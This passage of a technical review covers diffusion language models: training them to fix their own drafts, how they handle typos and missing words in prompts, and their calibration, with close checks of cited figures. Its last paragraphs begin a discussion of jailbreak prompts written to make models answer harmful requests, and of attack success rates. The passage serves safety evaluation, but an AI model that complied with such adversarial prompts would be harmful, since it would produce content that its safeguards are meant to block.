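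where z is the corrupted text, x\* the original and λ is 0.1. Predicting the original token at a replaced position means taking probability away from the wrong token there, and this is the very number that the sampler compares with its threshold. Visible tokens that are still correct add nothing to the loss.

To isolate the effect of the new term, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the LLaDA base model on the same code for 2,000 steps, one with each loss. The first column of results covers only the HumanEval exercises, and the others average over all the programs with one wrong token.

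| Model | Wrong token has the lowest confidence | Pass rate, one step | Pass rate, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base | 16.5% | 0.551 | 0.595 |
| Fine-tuned with masks only | 15.2% | 0.600 | 0.609 |
| Fine-tuned with masks and wrong tokens | 60.8% | 0.725 | 0.623 |

The new loss made the model much better at locating the error and improved its one-step pass rate by about 12 percentage points over training with masks alone. After four steps, most of that advantage was gone. Part of the drop came from scoring, because after training the model tended to start its code with a formatting marker, which made the scoring rule treat the program as empty. The advantage held for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Averaged over three training runs, its pass rate after one step was 0.189 with the new loss and 0.139 with masks alone. After four steps, the rates were 0.286 and 0.243.

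Since the benchmark's errors resemble the training noise, the model might have learned only to recognise that noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a second version of the benchmark in which each wrong token came from the base model's five most likely predictions for its position. The new loss still helped, but its advantage in giving the wrong token the lowest confidence fell by about half, and its advantage in the four-step pass rate fell by 28%.

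In the most realistic test, the models tried to repair incorrect programs they had written themselves. All of them almost always failed, with or without the new loss, so the test didn't show whether the loss helps. These programs differed from the reference solution by a median of 59 tokens, whereas the benchmark's programs have at most five wrong tokens. A program can be correct without matching the reference, so the repairs needed are smaller than that difference suggests. But a failed program often takes the wrong approach, and replacing one suspicious token at a time won't fix that.

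### Mixing masks and random tokens from the start

Von Rütte and colleagues used random tokens throughout training rather than only at the end. Their method, GIDD, mixes masks and random tokens in adjustable proportions and computes a loss at every position. Its sampler can change any token at any step. When a trained model repeatedly replaced tokens it scored as poor, the perplexity of its text, as measured by another language model, fell by up to 55%.

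In one of their examples, the model correctly changed "Mexico City is the largest city in France" to "Mexico City is the largest city in Mexico". In another, the draft had Alice start with five apples, give two to Bob and end up with none. The model changed the text so that she gives him all five, which made it consistent but altered the problem to fit the wrong answer. Denoising moves a text towards something a person might plausibly have written, and when two parts of a draft contradict each other, it may keep the wrong one.

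Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simplified GIDD in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction*. GIDD's sampler can turn a visible token back into a mask, so changing a word may take two steps. Their version, SCDD, replaces visible tokens directly and never masks them again. They tested repair by putting 5, 10, 20 or 50 random tokens into 512-token web texts and running a single denoising step. SCDD changed nearly all the wrong tokens and restored the exact original in 64% to 69% of cases.

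With 50 wrong tokens, that step cut the text's perplexity from 154.8 to 25.5, but with only five, perplexity rose slightly, from 22.0 to 23.8. Perplexity ended at around 24 or 25 regardless of how many errors the text began with, so the model's changes seem to do slightly more harm than good when the text is nearly clean. XDLM had the same weakness.

Zhang and colleagues found another drawback to putting a loss on every position, as GIDD does. When they added a small loss on correct visible tokens to their own method, the 0.5-billion-parameter model became more confident everywhere. In 53% of programs, no token fell below the remasking threshold at the first step, compared with 44% without the extra loss. With the extra loss, the pass rate fell from 0.204 after one step to 0.182 after four, while without it the rate rose from 0.197 to 0.205. These differences are small, and each version was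 trained only once.

DSL-LLaDA also puts a loss on every position, and it preserved clean text better than any other model in its test. The two results are compatible because the models change tokens in different ways. A model that overwrites tokens directly needs to learn when to keep them. But if the sampler remasks only tokens below a fixed confidence, learning to keep tokens can also raise the model's confidence in wrong ones above the threshold, so the sampler doesn't remask them.

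### What random noise costs

Random noise makes training harder. On held-out web text, a mask-only model had a perplexity of 24.7, while the SCDD models had 28.4 with up to 10% random tokens and 32.5 with up to 20%. The SCDD models also did worse than the mask-only model on five of seven common-sense benchmarks, but they generated better text. With 1,024 steps, the version trained with more noise produced text with a perplexity of 55.7, compared with 88.5 for the mask-only model. With 32 steps, the figures were 74.5 and 169.9.

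Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic DLM+*, explain this trade-off with a bound on how errors build up during generation. Let Bₖ measure how far the partly denoised text has drifted from the distribution that the network trained on after k steps. Then

$$B_{k+1}\le\eta\,B_k+\rho,$$

where ρ is the new error that each step can add and η is the share of the old error that survives the step. In masked diffusion, η is about 1 because the sampler never changes a visible token. With random noise, η is below 1 because every step can undo earlier damage. After 100 steps, the bound for masked diffusion is 100ρ. With η at 0.9, it levels off at 10ρ. Added up over all the steps, the total grows with the square of the number of steps for masks but only in proportion to it for random noise.

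This repeats the recovery arithmetic from the two-state model, which favours random noise only if ρ is similar for masking and random noise. Jiang and colleagues argue that the network's own error is harder to keep low with random noise. A mask marks exactly where the network has to make a prediction, whereas with random noise the network has to account for many possible originals at nearly every position. They also find that random noise makes the training signal noisier. If ρ were ten times as large for random noise as for masking, the two bounds in the example would be equal after 100 steps.

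Their measurements give stronger evidence that random tokens harm training than that they help with repair. On a dataset of news sentences, SEDD, an earlier method that works with either type of noise, had a test perplexity of 32.7 with masks and 40.7 with random tokens. If random noise allowed more repair, models trained with it should gain more from extra denoising steps. When the number of steps rose from 128 to 512 on this dataset, the perplexity of generated text fell by 17% for a mask-only model and 10% for SEDD with random tokens, and rose by 5% for GIDD. On longer web texts, the models trained with random tokens did improve more with extra steps, but they started from much worse scores.

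Jiang and colleagues propose a compromise in which the noise mostly replaces a token with one of similar meaning, which raises q in Bayes' rule for plausible errors. At first this made the model repeat itself on one topic, producing text such as "bone bone bone completely destroyed", so they added some fully random replacements to the training noise and a repetition penalty to the sampler. With both changes, the perplexity of generated news text fell from 74.5 at 128 steps to 36.6 at 512. This is a large improvement in fluency, but fluency alone doesn't show that the model replaces wrong tokens with right ones.

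### Training on the model's own mistakes

The most direct way to make training errors realistic is to have the model produce them. Schiff and colleagues do this with a two-pass method called ProSeCo. In the first pass, the model fills every mask in a training text with the most likely token, producing a complete draft that contains its own mistakes. In the second pass, it takes that draft as input and is trained to predict the true text at every position. During generation, the sampler alternates between filling masks and running this correction on the full draft, and it can overwrite any token it has already filled in.

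They fine-tuned the base version of LLaDA in several ways on the same data, then tested the resulting models on programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP) and maths problems (GSM8K and MATH).

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, masks only | 58.5% | 56.9% | 88.9% | 46.6% |
| LLaDA, masks and random tokens | 64.0% | 56.9% | 89.0% | 48.5% |
| ProSeCo, no correction during generation | 69.5% | 57.4% | 91.4% | 52.0% |
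| ProSeCo, with correction | 72.6% | 69.3% | 92.2% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, left to right | 63.4% | 70.9% | 81.1% | 47.4% |

Training on the model's own mistakes beat training on random tokens on all four benchmarks. Each ProSeCo training step needs two passes through the network, so Schiff and colleagues also trained the mask-only model for twice as many steps, but it still scored lower than ProSeCo on every benchmark.

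However, much of the improvement occurs without repair. On every benchmark except MBPP, the model achieved more than 60% of its gain over the mask-only model even when the sampler never overwrote a token. The researchers suggest that seeing flawed drafts in training may make the network more robust to flawed context, which this report calls tolerance. On MBPP, correction during generation accounts for nearly all of the 12-point gain.

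Without training on corrupted text, letting the sampler remask committed tokens didn't help. Applying ReMDM, a sampler that does this, to the mask-only model lowered its scores by 6.9 points on MBPP, 2.4 on HumanEval and 0.4 on each set of maths problems.

Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, tried a similar change on LLaDA2.1, a later LLaDA model that can already overwrite visible tokens. Its original training used random replacements. Yao continued the training on 50,000 documents, took most of the errors from the model's own drafts, and left the sampler unchanged.

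| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Edits per 100 tokens before | Edits per 100 tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMATH (school maths) | 82.3% | 87.8% | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 82.4% | 84.0% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 43.7% | 44.6% | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 30.0% | 30.0% | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The model made fewer edits on every benchmark, and its accuracy either rose or stayed the same. Many of the original edits were apparently unnecessary or harmful. On the school maths problems, most of the gain came from cases where the model's reasoning had been correct but its final number had been wrong.

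The experiment can't show how much of this is due to the source of the errors, because Yao compared the new model with the released one and not with a copy given the same extra training on random errors. The new model's answers to the school maths problems were also 56% longer, which may have helped by itself.

Another option is to leave the diffusion model unchanged and train a separate error detector on its mistakes. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* does this, and deliberately gives the detector the finished draft without the model's confidence or a record of which tokens were visible when the model wrote it. In training, the tokens that were already visible are always correct, so a detector with this record could learn never to flag them.

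Adding such a detector to Dream raised its scores on all seven benchmarks tested by 0.1 to 2.9 points, with the same number of denoising steps. In tests on a smaller model, remasking worked best in the last 20% to 40% of the steps. Remasking from the beginning ruined the text because there was too little context to correct anything. A wrong token from the first few steps may therefore influence many others before the sampler can usefully reconsider it.

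Methods that replace tokens one for one cannot fix some errors. If a draft of "Rain fell on the tin roof" leaves out "fell", every later word is one place too far to the left. Inserting "fell" would fix this, but a model that can only replace tokens has to rewrite every position after "Rain". *Beyond Replacement* (2026) therefore trains a model to insert and delete tokens as well, using drafts that contain the model's own intermediate errors.

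The main methods compare as follows.

| Method | Wrong tokens in training | Visible tokens that carry a loss | How a visible token changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard masked diffusion | none | none | it doesn't |
| Corrective models (Zhang and colleagues) | random | wrong ones only | remasked if confidence is low, then predicted again |
| GIDD | random | all | replaced or remasked |
| SCDD | random | all | replaced directly |
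| ProSeCo | the model's own | all | replaced during correction passes |
| LLaDA2.1, as retrained by Yao | mostly the model's own | all | replaced if another token is likely enough |

### Comparisons with left-to-right models

Few of these experiments compare repair in diffusion models with repair in left-to-right models. Yu and colleagues included left-to-right models only in their summarisation tests, where DSL-LLaDA beat Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on one set of very short summaries and lost to them on long ones. Wang and colleagues compared SCDD only with other diffusion models in their main experiments, and Yao compared two versions of the same model.

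Schiff and colleagues also compared ProSeCo with Llama 3.1, and ProSeCo scored higher on three of the four benchmarks. But Llama did not get the fine-tuning that ProSeCo's version of LLaDA received, and even the mask-only LLaDA outscored Llama on GSM8K by almost eight points. On the web-text test described earlier for ReMDM, the small left-to-right model had a higher MAUVE score than ProSeCo with the same number of passes (0.76 versus 0.60).

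Only Zhang and colleagues gave the same planted errors to both diffusion and left-to-right models. They asked GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial left-to-right model, to fix the programs that contained one wrong token. It succeeded in 79.0% of cases when it wrote only the edits and in 80.2% when it rewrote the whole function. Of the diffusion models, Dream reached 77.6% at best, and LLaDA with the corrective training reached 72.5%. A left-to-right model can't change a token in place, but it can copy out the program with the mistake corrected, and here that worked at least as well as the diffusion models' corrections.

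The diffusion models needed two passes, while the left-to-right models needed a median of 30 to write edits and 89 to rewrite the function. But each diffusion pass reprocesses the whole program, so the diffusion models don't necessarily use less computation. The models also differ in size, training data and instruction tuning, so the small gap in accuracy is weak evidence about the two ways of generating text.

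## Do diffusion models cope better with typos and missing words in the prompt?

Training a diffusion model to repair its own drafts doesn't let it repair a user's question, because the sampler never changes the prompt. Any advantage has to come from tolerating errors in the prompt. The usual reason to expect one is two-sided attention, but it isn't obvious that left-to-right models should do worse. In "What is the cpaital of France?", a left-to-right model's internal representation of "cpaital" draws only on the words before it, while a diffusion model can also use "of France", which makes "capital" easy to infer. However, a left-to-right model processes the whole question before it starts to answer, and it can attend to "cpaital" when it processes "France".

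Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, measured the difference by comparing instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA with LLaMA-3 8B and Dream with Qwen2.5 7B. They used questions from TriviaQA, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark.

Five kinds of noise changed characters, by swapping letters, deleting them, inserting them, replacing them with letters from neighbouring keys, or replacing them with homoglyphs (lookalike letters from other alphabets). Four kinds changed words, by deleting them, shuffling them locally, repeating them or substituting synonyms. At a rate of 15%, letter swaps turned "What is the capital of France?" into "Wha tis hte cpaital of Farce?", and word deletion turned it into "What is the of France?" The researchers applied each kind of character noise at four rates and each kind of word noise at three, giving 32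 conditions with 200 questions each. The noise could fall anywhere in the prompt, including the instructions and the answer choices.

### Relative and absolute losses

The study's main measure is the share of a model's clean accuracy that noise removes:

$$\mathrm{RDI}(r)=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_r}{A_{\text{clean}}},$$

where A_clean is accuracy on clean prompts and Aᵣ is accuracy at noise rate r. A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a degradation index of 0.25. The table gives averages over the 32 conditions.

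| Questions | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Points lost | Degradation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | LLaDA | 18.5% | 12.8% | 5.7 | 0.319 |
| | LLaMA-3 | 54.5% | 32.3% | 22.2 | 0.408 |
| | Dream | 22.0% | 14.4% | 7.6 | 0.345 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 13.3 | 0.333 |
| GSM8K | LLaDA | 62.5% | 43.4% | 19.1 | 0.306 |
| | LLaMA-3 | 46.0% | 24.5% | 21.5 | 0.470 |
| | Dream | 19.0% | 12.1% | 6.9 | 0.374 |
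| | Qwen2.5 | 82.5% | 56.8% | 25.7 | 0.315 |
| ARC-Challenge | LLaDA | 86.0% | 64.3% | 21.7 | 0.252 |
| | LLaMA-3 | 84.0% | 54.2% | 29.8 | 0.354 |
| | Dream | 81.5% | 64.9% | 16.6 | 0.204 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 90.0% | 72.0% | 18.0 | 0.200 |

By this index, LLaDA degraded less than LLaMA-3 in 88% of conditions on TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge and in 91% on GSM8K. All three advantages were statistically significant. Dream degraded less than Qwen2.5 in only 41% of conditions on TriviaQA, 34% on GSM8K and 47% on ARC-Challenge. The average difference between Dream and Qwen2.5 was indistinguishable from zero on TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge, but Dream did significantly worse on GSM8K, by 0.059.

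A model can have a low index and still answer few noisy questions correctly. LLaDA has the better index on TriviaQA, yet LLaMA-3 answered more noisy questions correctly (32.3%) than LLaDA answered clean ones (18.5%). A program that answered "B" to every multiple-choice question would have a perfect index of zero. Measuring relative instead of absolute losses can also reverse a result. On GSM8K, Dream lost 7 points and Qwen2.5 lost 26, but Dream has the worse index because its accuracy was so low to begin with.

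Guessing also affects the index, because a model that guesses on ARC-Challenge gets about 25% right with or without noise. Subtracting 25 points from every score raises LLaDA's index from 0.25 to 0.36 and LLaMA-3's from 0.35 to 0.51, while Dream and Qwen2.5 remain nearly equal at 0.29 and 0.28. The ARC-Challenge comparison between LLaDA and LLaMA-3 is the easiest to interpret, since the two start within two points of each other. LLaDA finished ten points ahead, a real advantage by either measure.

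### Is it the architecture or the weights?

Because the advantage appeared in one pair but not the other, Yadav and colleagues conclude that robustness to everyday noise depends on a model's particular weights, and so on its training, and doesn't follow from the diffusion architecture.

Comparing the two left-to-right models in their results gives a stronger argument. LLaMA-3's index is higher than Qwen2.5's by 0.075 on TriviaQA, 0.155 on GSM8K and 0.154 on ARC-Challenge. Those gaps are about as large as the gaps between LLaMA-3 and LLaDA. Against Qwen2.5, LLaDA is ahead by about 0.01 on two question sets and behind by 0.05 on the third. LLaDA looks robust largely because it is being compared with LLaMA-3, which is fragile. Zheng and colleagues, in their tests of oddly split tokens, also found that Qwen2.5 tolerated damaged input better than a Llama model of similar size.

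LLaDA and LLaMA-3 were trained differently, and they also seem to split text into tokens differently. Yadav and colleagues write that LLaDA uses LLaMA-3's tokenizer, but *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes a custom one with 126,000 tokens. This matters for typos because the tokenizer determines which fragments a misspelt word breaks into.

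Dream and Qwen2.5 come closer to a controlled comparison, since Dream began as a copy of Qwen2.5's weights and seems to retain much of the original model. In *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) added the weight changes from Qwen2.5's instruction tuning to the Dream base model, which raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points without any further training. Dream only tied Qwen2.5 on ARC-Challenge, though it should have done better if diffusion by itself made models tolerant of typos.

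The control is imperfect in two ways. First, Dream may not be a typical diffusion model. According to *MDPO*, it was trained left-to-right on 18 trillion tokens before its diffusion training on 580 billion, and it still tends to be most confident about the earliest blank positions. Second, the released models had different instruction tuning. Ye and colleagues gave Dream only supervised examples, while Qwen2.5 also went through reinforcement learning.

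Two studies have better designs, though neither tests noisy prompts. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen2.5 and Dream base models on the same 100,000 maths examples for another purpose, and testing such a pair on noisy prompts would be a natural next step. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) compares a left-to-right and a masked diffusion model of the same size with aligned training. It adds noise to the models' weights instead of the prompts, but it separates the gap that exists without noise from the extra loss that noise causes.

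### Dream's score on GSM8K

Dream's clean accuracy of 19.0% on GSM8K in the noise study looks wrong, because Ye and colleagues list 81.0% for the same model, 62 points higher. The other models also scored lower in the noise study than in Ye and colleagues' figures, but the gaps are smaller, at 32 points for LLaMA-3 (listed at 78.3%), 16 for LLaDA (78.6%) and 9 for Qwen2.5 (91.6%).

The study's own calibration results contradict the 19%. To compute expected calibration error, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps. The result can't be smaller than the gap between overall confidence and overall accuracy. Yadav and colleagues report an average confidence of 0.983 and a calibration error of 0.183 for Dream on clean GSM8K prompts, so its accuracy must have been at least 0.80. With an accuracy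 of 0.19, the error would have been at least 0.79. Dream's figures for TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge have smaller conflicts of the same kind, while the other three models' figures are consistent on all three question sets.

The most likely explanation is that the accuracy figures come from an earlier run with the wrong sampler. The researchers warn that Dream's default sampler, which fills positions in random order, makes scores on long answers three to four times lower, and they mention a later run with a corrected sampler. A fourfold drop would turn a score of 80% into 20%. Poor sampler settings can lower accuracy this much. *Improving the Throughput of Diffusion-based Large Language Models* (2025) tested deliberately poor settings on 100 GSM8K questions and found accuracies between 1% and 28% for Dream and between 8% and 35% for LLaDA.

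If that is what happened, Dream's significant disadvantage on GSM8K is weak evidence about diffusion. The result is also fragile, because Dream answered only 38 of the 200 clean questions correctly. Four more correct answers on clean prompts would raise its index by 0.06, as much as the whole reported disadvantage.

In a smaller test, the disadvantage reversed. Yadav and colleagues repeated three noise types at a rate of 20%, but corrupted only the question, not the instructions. With 50 questions, Dream's index on GSM8K was 0.383 and Qwen2.5's was 0.460. LLaDA stayed ahead of LLaMA-3 on all three sets, but its lead on GSM8K was only 0.039 with 100 questions. When the same noise types were applied to the whole prompt, that lead had been roughly 0.2, averaged over several rates. Some of LLaDA's advantage on GSM8K may therefore come from coping with damaged instructions. The model had to put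 its final number after a special marker, and if it misses that instruction, it can lose the point even when its arithmetic is right.

### Which noise does the damage?

For LLaDA and LLaMA-3, the researchers also summarised degradation by type of noise, combining the different rates. Lower figures are better.

| Noise | LLaDA, TriviaQA | LLaMA-3, TriviaQA | LLaDA, GSM8K | LLaMA-3, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
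| Swapped letters | 0.641 | 0.645 | 0.525 | 0.701 |
| Deleted letters | 0.551 | 0.635 | 0.580 | 0.749 |
| Inserted letters | 0.470 | 0.584 | 0.348 | 0.551 |
| Neighbouring keys | 0.454 | 0.647 | 0.266 | 0.537 |
| Homoglyphs | 0.441 | 0.573 | 0.129 | 0.389 |
| Deleted words | 0.196 | 0.259 | 0.560 | 0.766 |
| Shuffled words | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.058 | 0.291 |
| Synonyms | 0.108 | 0.156 | 0.242 | 0.280 |
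| Repeated words | 0.007 | 0.037 | 0.106 | 0.201 |

Missing words hurt performance much more on maths problems than on trivia questions, presumably because a trivia question often contains several clues to its answer, while a maths problem may need every word.

The paper's commentary doesn't match these figures. Yadav and colleagues write that homoglyphs (lookalike letters) were consistently the most damaging character noise for diffusion models, and suggest that they produce rare tokens that disrupt two-sided attention. But homoglyphs were the least damaging character noise for LLaDA on both question sets, and LLaDA handled them better than LLaMA-3 did. They also write that word-level noise was disproportionately damaging to diffusion models, though LLaDA had a lower figure than LLaMA-3 for all four kinds.

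The researchers motivate the study partly with the idea that early typos cause cascading errors in left-to-right models, but they spread the noise over the whole prompt and don't report results by its position. Testing the idea would mean putting the same typo near the beginning of some prompts and near the end of others.

The noise was also much heavier than ordinary typing mistakes. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for altering test questions, reports that realistic typos lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by an average of 2.3 points. In the noise study, average losses on that question set ranged from 17 to 30 points. The two studies used different scoring, and *perturber*'s typos affected only the question, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

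Heavy noise can also change the right answer. If a swap turns 48 into 84, a model that correctly solves the problem as written gets no credit. In a follow-up on GSM8K, *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) found that letter swaps at a rate of 15% altered at least one number in 54% of prompts. LLaMA-3, used as a judge, found that only 28% of the noisy prompts still posed the original problem. LLaDA's accuracy on those was 33.3%, no better than its 37.2% overall, so altered problems don't seem to account for most of its errors. But LLaMA-3's verdicts barely agreed with the simple check for altered numbers, and may have been unreliable.

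The follow-up is the closest to a replication, although the same three researchers wrote it. On 400 GSM8K prompts, letter swaps reduced LLaDA's accuracy from 56.0% to 37.3%, an index of 0.33. LLaMA-3 scored 31.5% on the noisy prompts, but the paper doesn't report its score on clean prompts, so we can't confirm from this result that LLaDA loses less accuracy.

Yadav and colleagues also tested real misspellings from a Wikipedia list, which changed about 16% of the words but none of the numbers. LLaDA answered 76.5% of these prompts correctly, 20 points higher than its score on clean prompts. The two scores must therefore come from different settings, so the effect of the misspellings is unknown. It may have been small, since 76.5% is close to LLaDA's published score of 78.6%.

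### How many questions would settle it?

A sample of 200 questions is too small to detect modest differences in any single condition. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For two models that each answer every question once, with separate samples of questions, it reduces to

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{\delta^2},$$

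where p_A and p_B are the models' accuracies, δ is the difference to detect, and the two z values set the risks of a false alarm and a missed effect. With accuracies near 50%, a difference of five points, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, this gives 2.8² × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 1,600 questions per model. The full GSM8K test set has only 1,319, according to *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

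Giving both models the same questions helps, because they tend to get the same ones wrong. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores is then usually close to the variance of one model's score. That halves the number of questions needed to about 800. By the same arithmetic, 200 questions can reliably detect differences of about 14 points with separate samples and 10 points with shared ones. Comparing how much two models' scores drop when the prompt is corrupted takes even more questions, because it depends on four scores instead of two.

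Averaging over 32 conditions reduces the noise, but not as much as 32 separate experiments would. Yadav and colleagues treat the conditions as independent in their significance tests, but every index for a given model and question set uses the same clean score, so a lucky or unlucky clean run shifts all 32 together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem, several paraphrases of one question, by resampling whole questions. In Miller's examples, accounting for related questions tripled the margin of error on one benchmark. Some of LLaDA's advantages over LLaMA-3 are probably large enough to survive such a correction, but Dream's disadvantage on GSM8K probably isn't.

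### Confidence under noise

A drop in confidence could warn that a model has misread a noisy question. In the first study, Yadav and colleagues defined confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of its answer. Even on clean TriviaQA questions, LLaDA was overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.999 and an accuracy of 18.5%. With 30% noise, the left-to-right models' confidence fell along with their accuracy, but the diffusion models' confidence stayed at 0.93 or above while their accuracy fell sharply.

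Part of LLaDA's calibration error comes from how the researchers measured confidence. They ran the diffusion model once over its finished answer, so each token it scored was already in its input, whereas a left-to-right model scores each token before that token enters its input. Using LLaDA's probabilities from when it committed each token lowered its average calibration error from 0.433 to 0.385, still about twice LLaMA-3's 0.187. When the researchers used the lowest token confidence in each answer instead of the mean, LLaMA-3 had the higher error, at 0.567 against LLaDA's 0.360, though they regard that measure as degenerate.

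Diffusion models can also produce well-calibrated scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, which classifies text as safe or unsafe by comparing how well each label explains it. It had the lowest calibration error of the safety classifiers compared, at 0.0875.

The ranking of confidence scores matters more than their level for deciding which answers to trust. The follow-up measured the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

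| Model | Clean prompts | Noisy prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.666 | 0.575 |
| Dream | 0.565 | 0.540 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.624 | 0.612 |

In Yadav and colleagues' results, the diffusion models ranked their answers worse than the left-to-right models on noisy prompts mostly because they already did so on clean ones. The average gap between the two families was about 0.07 on clean prompts and 0.06 on noisy ones, and noise lowered LLaMA-3's figure more than LLaDA's. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that noise destroys more of the ranking in diffusion models. Generating ten more answers and checking how often they agreed worked better than any of the confidence scores, and raised LLaDA's figure on noisy prompts to 0.842.

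### Does the fault lie in decoding?

To find out why noise causes errors, Yadav and colleagues trained probes, simple linear classifiers that take a model's internal state at a token and predict whether the token is corrupted. At the best layer, the probes were more than 93% accurate for all four models. The researchers reasoned that if a model represents the corruption, the errors must arise later, during decoding, when it generates the answer. In the abstract and conclusion, they attribute the errors entirely to decoding, but in the section on the probes they say only that the results are consistent with this.

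A successful probe can't show where the model fails, because a probe can detect corruption without recovering the original text. "Cpaital" breaks into unusual fragments, so a classifier could flag it from its spelling alone, even if the model hadn't identified the intended word. In "What is the of France?", a probe might detect that a word is missing, but no decoder could determine whether it was "capital", "president" or "population". The probes also learned from labelled examples of corruption, so they may rely on patterns that the model doesn't use in its own computation.

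The division into reading and decoding is doubtful for diffusion models. LLaDA passes the prompt and the response through the same layers at every step, so it has no separate decoder that could cause the errors. The probes worked equally well on the left-to-right models LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, so their results can't explain a difference between the two kinds of model. Yadav and colleagues report that left-to-right models shift their attention in response to noise and that diffusion models lack this mechanism, but they measured attention only in the left-to-right models.

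The follow-up makes the decoding explanation less likely. On the same scale as the table above, a probe scored 0.986 at telling clean prompts from noisy ones, but only 0.548 at predicting whether LLaDA's answer was right. The researchers then asked LLaDA and LLaMA-3 to rewrite the noisy problems they had confidently got wrong, and to solve the rewritten versions. LLaDA recovered 74% of the original numbers and LLaMA-3 recovered 69%. Each then reached the right answer about 23% of the time and repeated its old mistake about 27% of the time. None of the differences was significant, so two-sided attention gave LLaDA no clear advantage in working out what a garbled problem meant.

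Yadav and colleagues also pushed LLaDA's internal states in the direction their classifier associated with correct answers, but the model's accuracy didn't change. They now write that the corrupted reading is "fixed upstream in prompt encoding", which is nearly the opposite of their first diagnosis. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports a similar result for code. Classifiers reading the internal states of either kind of model could partly predict whether a program was correct, but the interventions it tested didn't show how to turn that signal into a useful repair.

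Activation patching would directly test where the damage occurs. Researchers would run the model on the noisy prompt, replace its internal state for the damaged word with the state from the clean prompt, and check whether this restored the right answer. Repeating this at different layers and denoising steps would show when the damage becomes irreversible. The first paper leaves this to future work.

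### Masking and refilling suspect words

A masked diffusion model seems to have an advantage with noisy prompts, because software can mask a suspicious word and have the model fill it in before answering. Yadav and colleagues tried this with LLaDA. Their method masks each prompt token in turn and records the probability the model gives the original token. It then masks the least likely tokens together, fills them in over a short diffusion run and generates an answer from the repaired prompt as usual. One variant used a spell-checker to choose which tokens to mask.

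The table shows the results on GSM8K with 15% of characters replaced by neighbouring keys. LLaDA's accuracy on the clean prompts was 62.5%.

| Tokens masked and refilled | Accuracy | Average tokens changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 0 |
| The two least likely | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| The ten least likely | 48.0% | 4.6 |
| All with a probability below 0.1 | 39.5% | 17.5 |
| All with a probability below 0.5 | 28.5% | 23.0 |
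| Those flagged by the spell-checker | 42.5% | 9.0 |

The best result was one extra correct answer out of 200. The researchers say the method failed because the model gives corrupted tokens a probability close to 1, so it can't find them. That doesn't fit the rows with thresholds, where the method changed 17 to 23 tokens per prompt. More likely, it flagged too many correct tokens. In "Tom has 15 apples", nothing makes 15 more likely than 12, so a correct number looks as suspicious as a typo, and refilling it with another number changes the math problem. The spell-checker made similar mistakes with names and mathematical variables.

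Yadav and colleagues argue that the failed repairs support their view that the fault lies in decoding, because changing the prompt then shouldn't help. But a perfect repair would help, since it would restore the clean prompt, on which LLaDA scores 62.5%. The experiment shows that these repairs were poor, and poor repairs would fail whether or not the fault was in decoding.

Training on noisy prompts worked somewhat better. In the follow-up, Yadav and colleagues trained a small add-on to LLaDA on 200 noisy problems so that its predictions matched those for the clean versions. Accuracy rose from 37% to 49% on 100 noisy prompts, which they say recovers most of the loss. On the larger set of 400 prompts, it rose only from 37.2% to 40.5%, recovering less than a fifth of the 19 points lost to noise. The method doesn't depend on diffusion, and three variants designed for diffusion models did no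 better.

In *Noise Your Prompt*, Jung (2026) added noise to the prompt throughout training, using small models that denoise numerical vectors instead of masking tokens. This raised the share of hard Sudoku puzzles solved from 3.7% to 24.7% and improved summaries, but not dialogue. Jung tested the models only on clean prompts, so these gains show that prompt noise can help a model learn a task, but whether it also helps with typos remains untested.

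## Do adversarial prompts written for left-to-right models fail on diffusion models?

An adversarial prompt is designed to make a model misbehave, usually by answering a harmful request it would normally refuse. Researchers measure these prompts by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge rates the response as harmful compliance. The judge is usually another language model, but some studies search the response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" instead.

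Adversarial prompts developed on left-to-right models often work poorly on diffusion models, as the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) also reports. But Zhang, Xie and colleagues point out in *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models* that failed attacks don't show whether the models are safe. The models may resist manipulation, or the attacks may not suit them.

### Optimised suffixes

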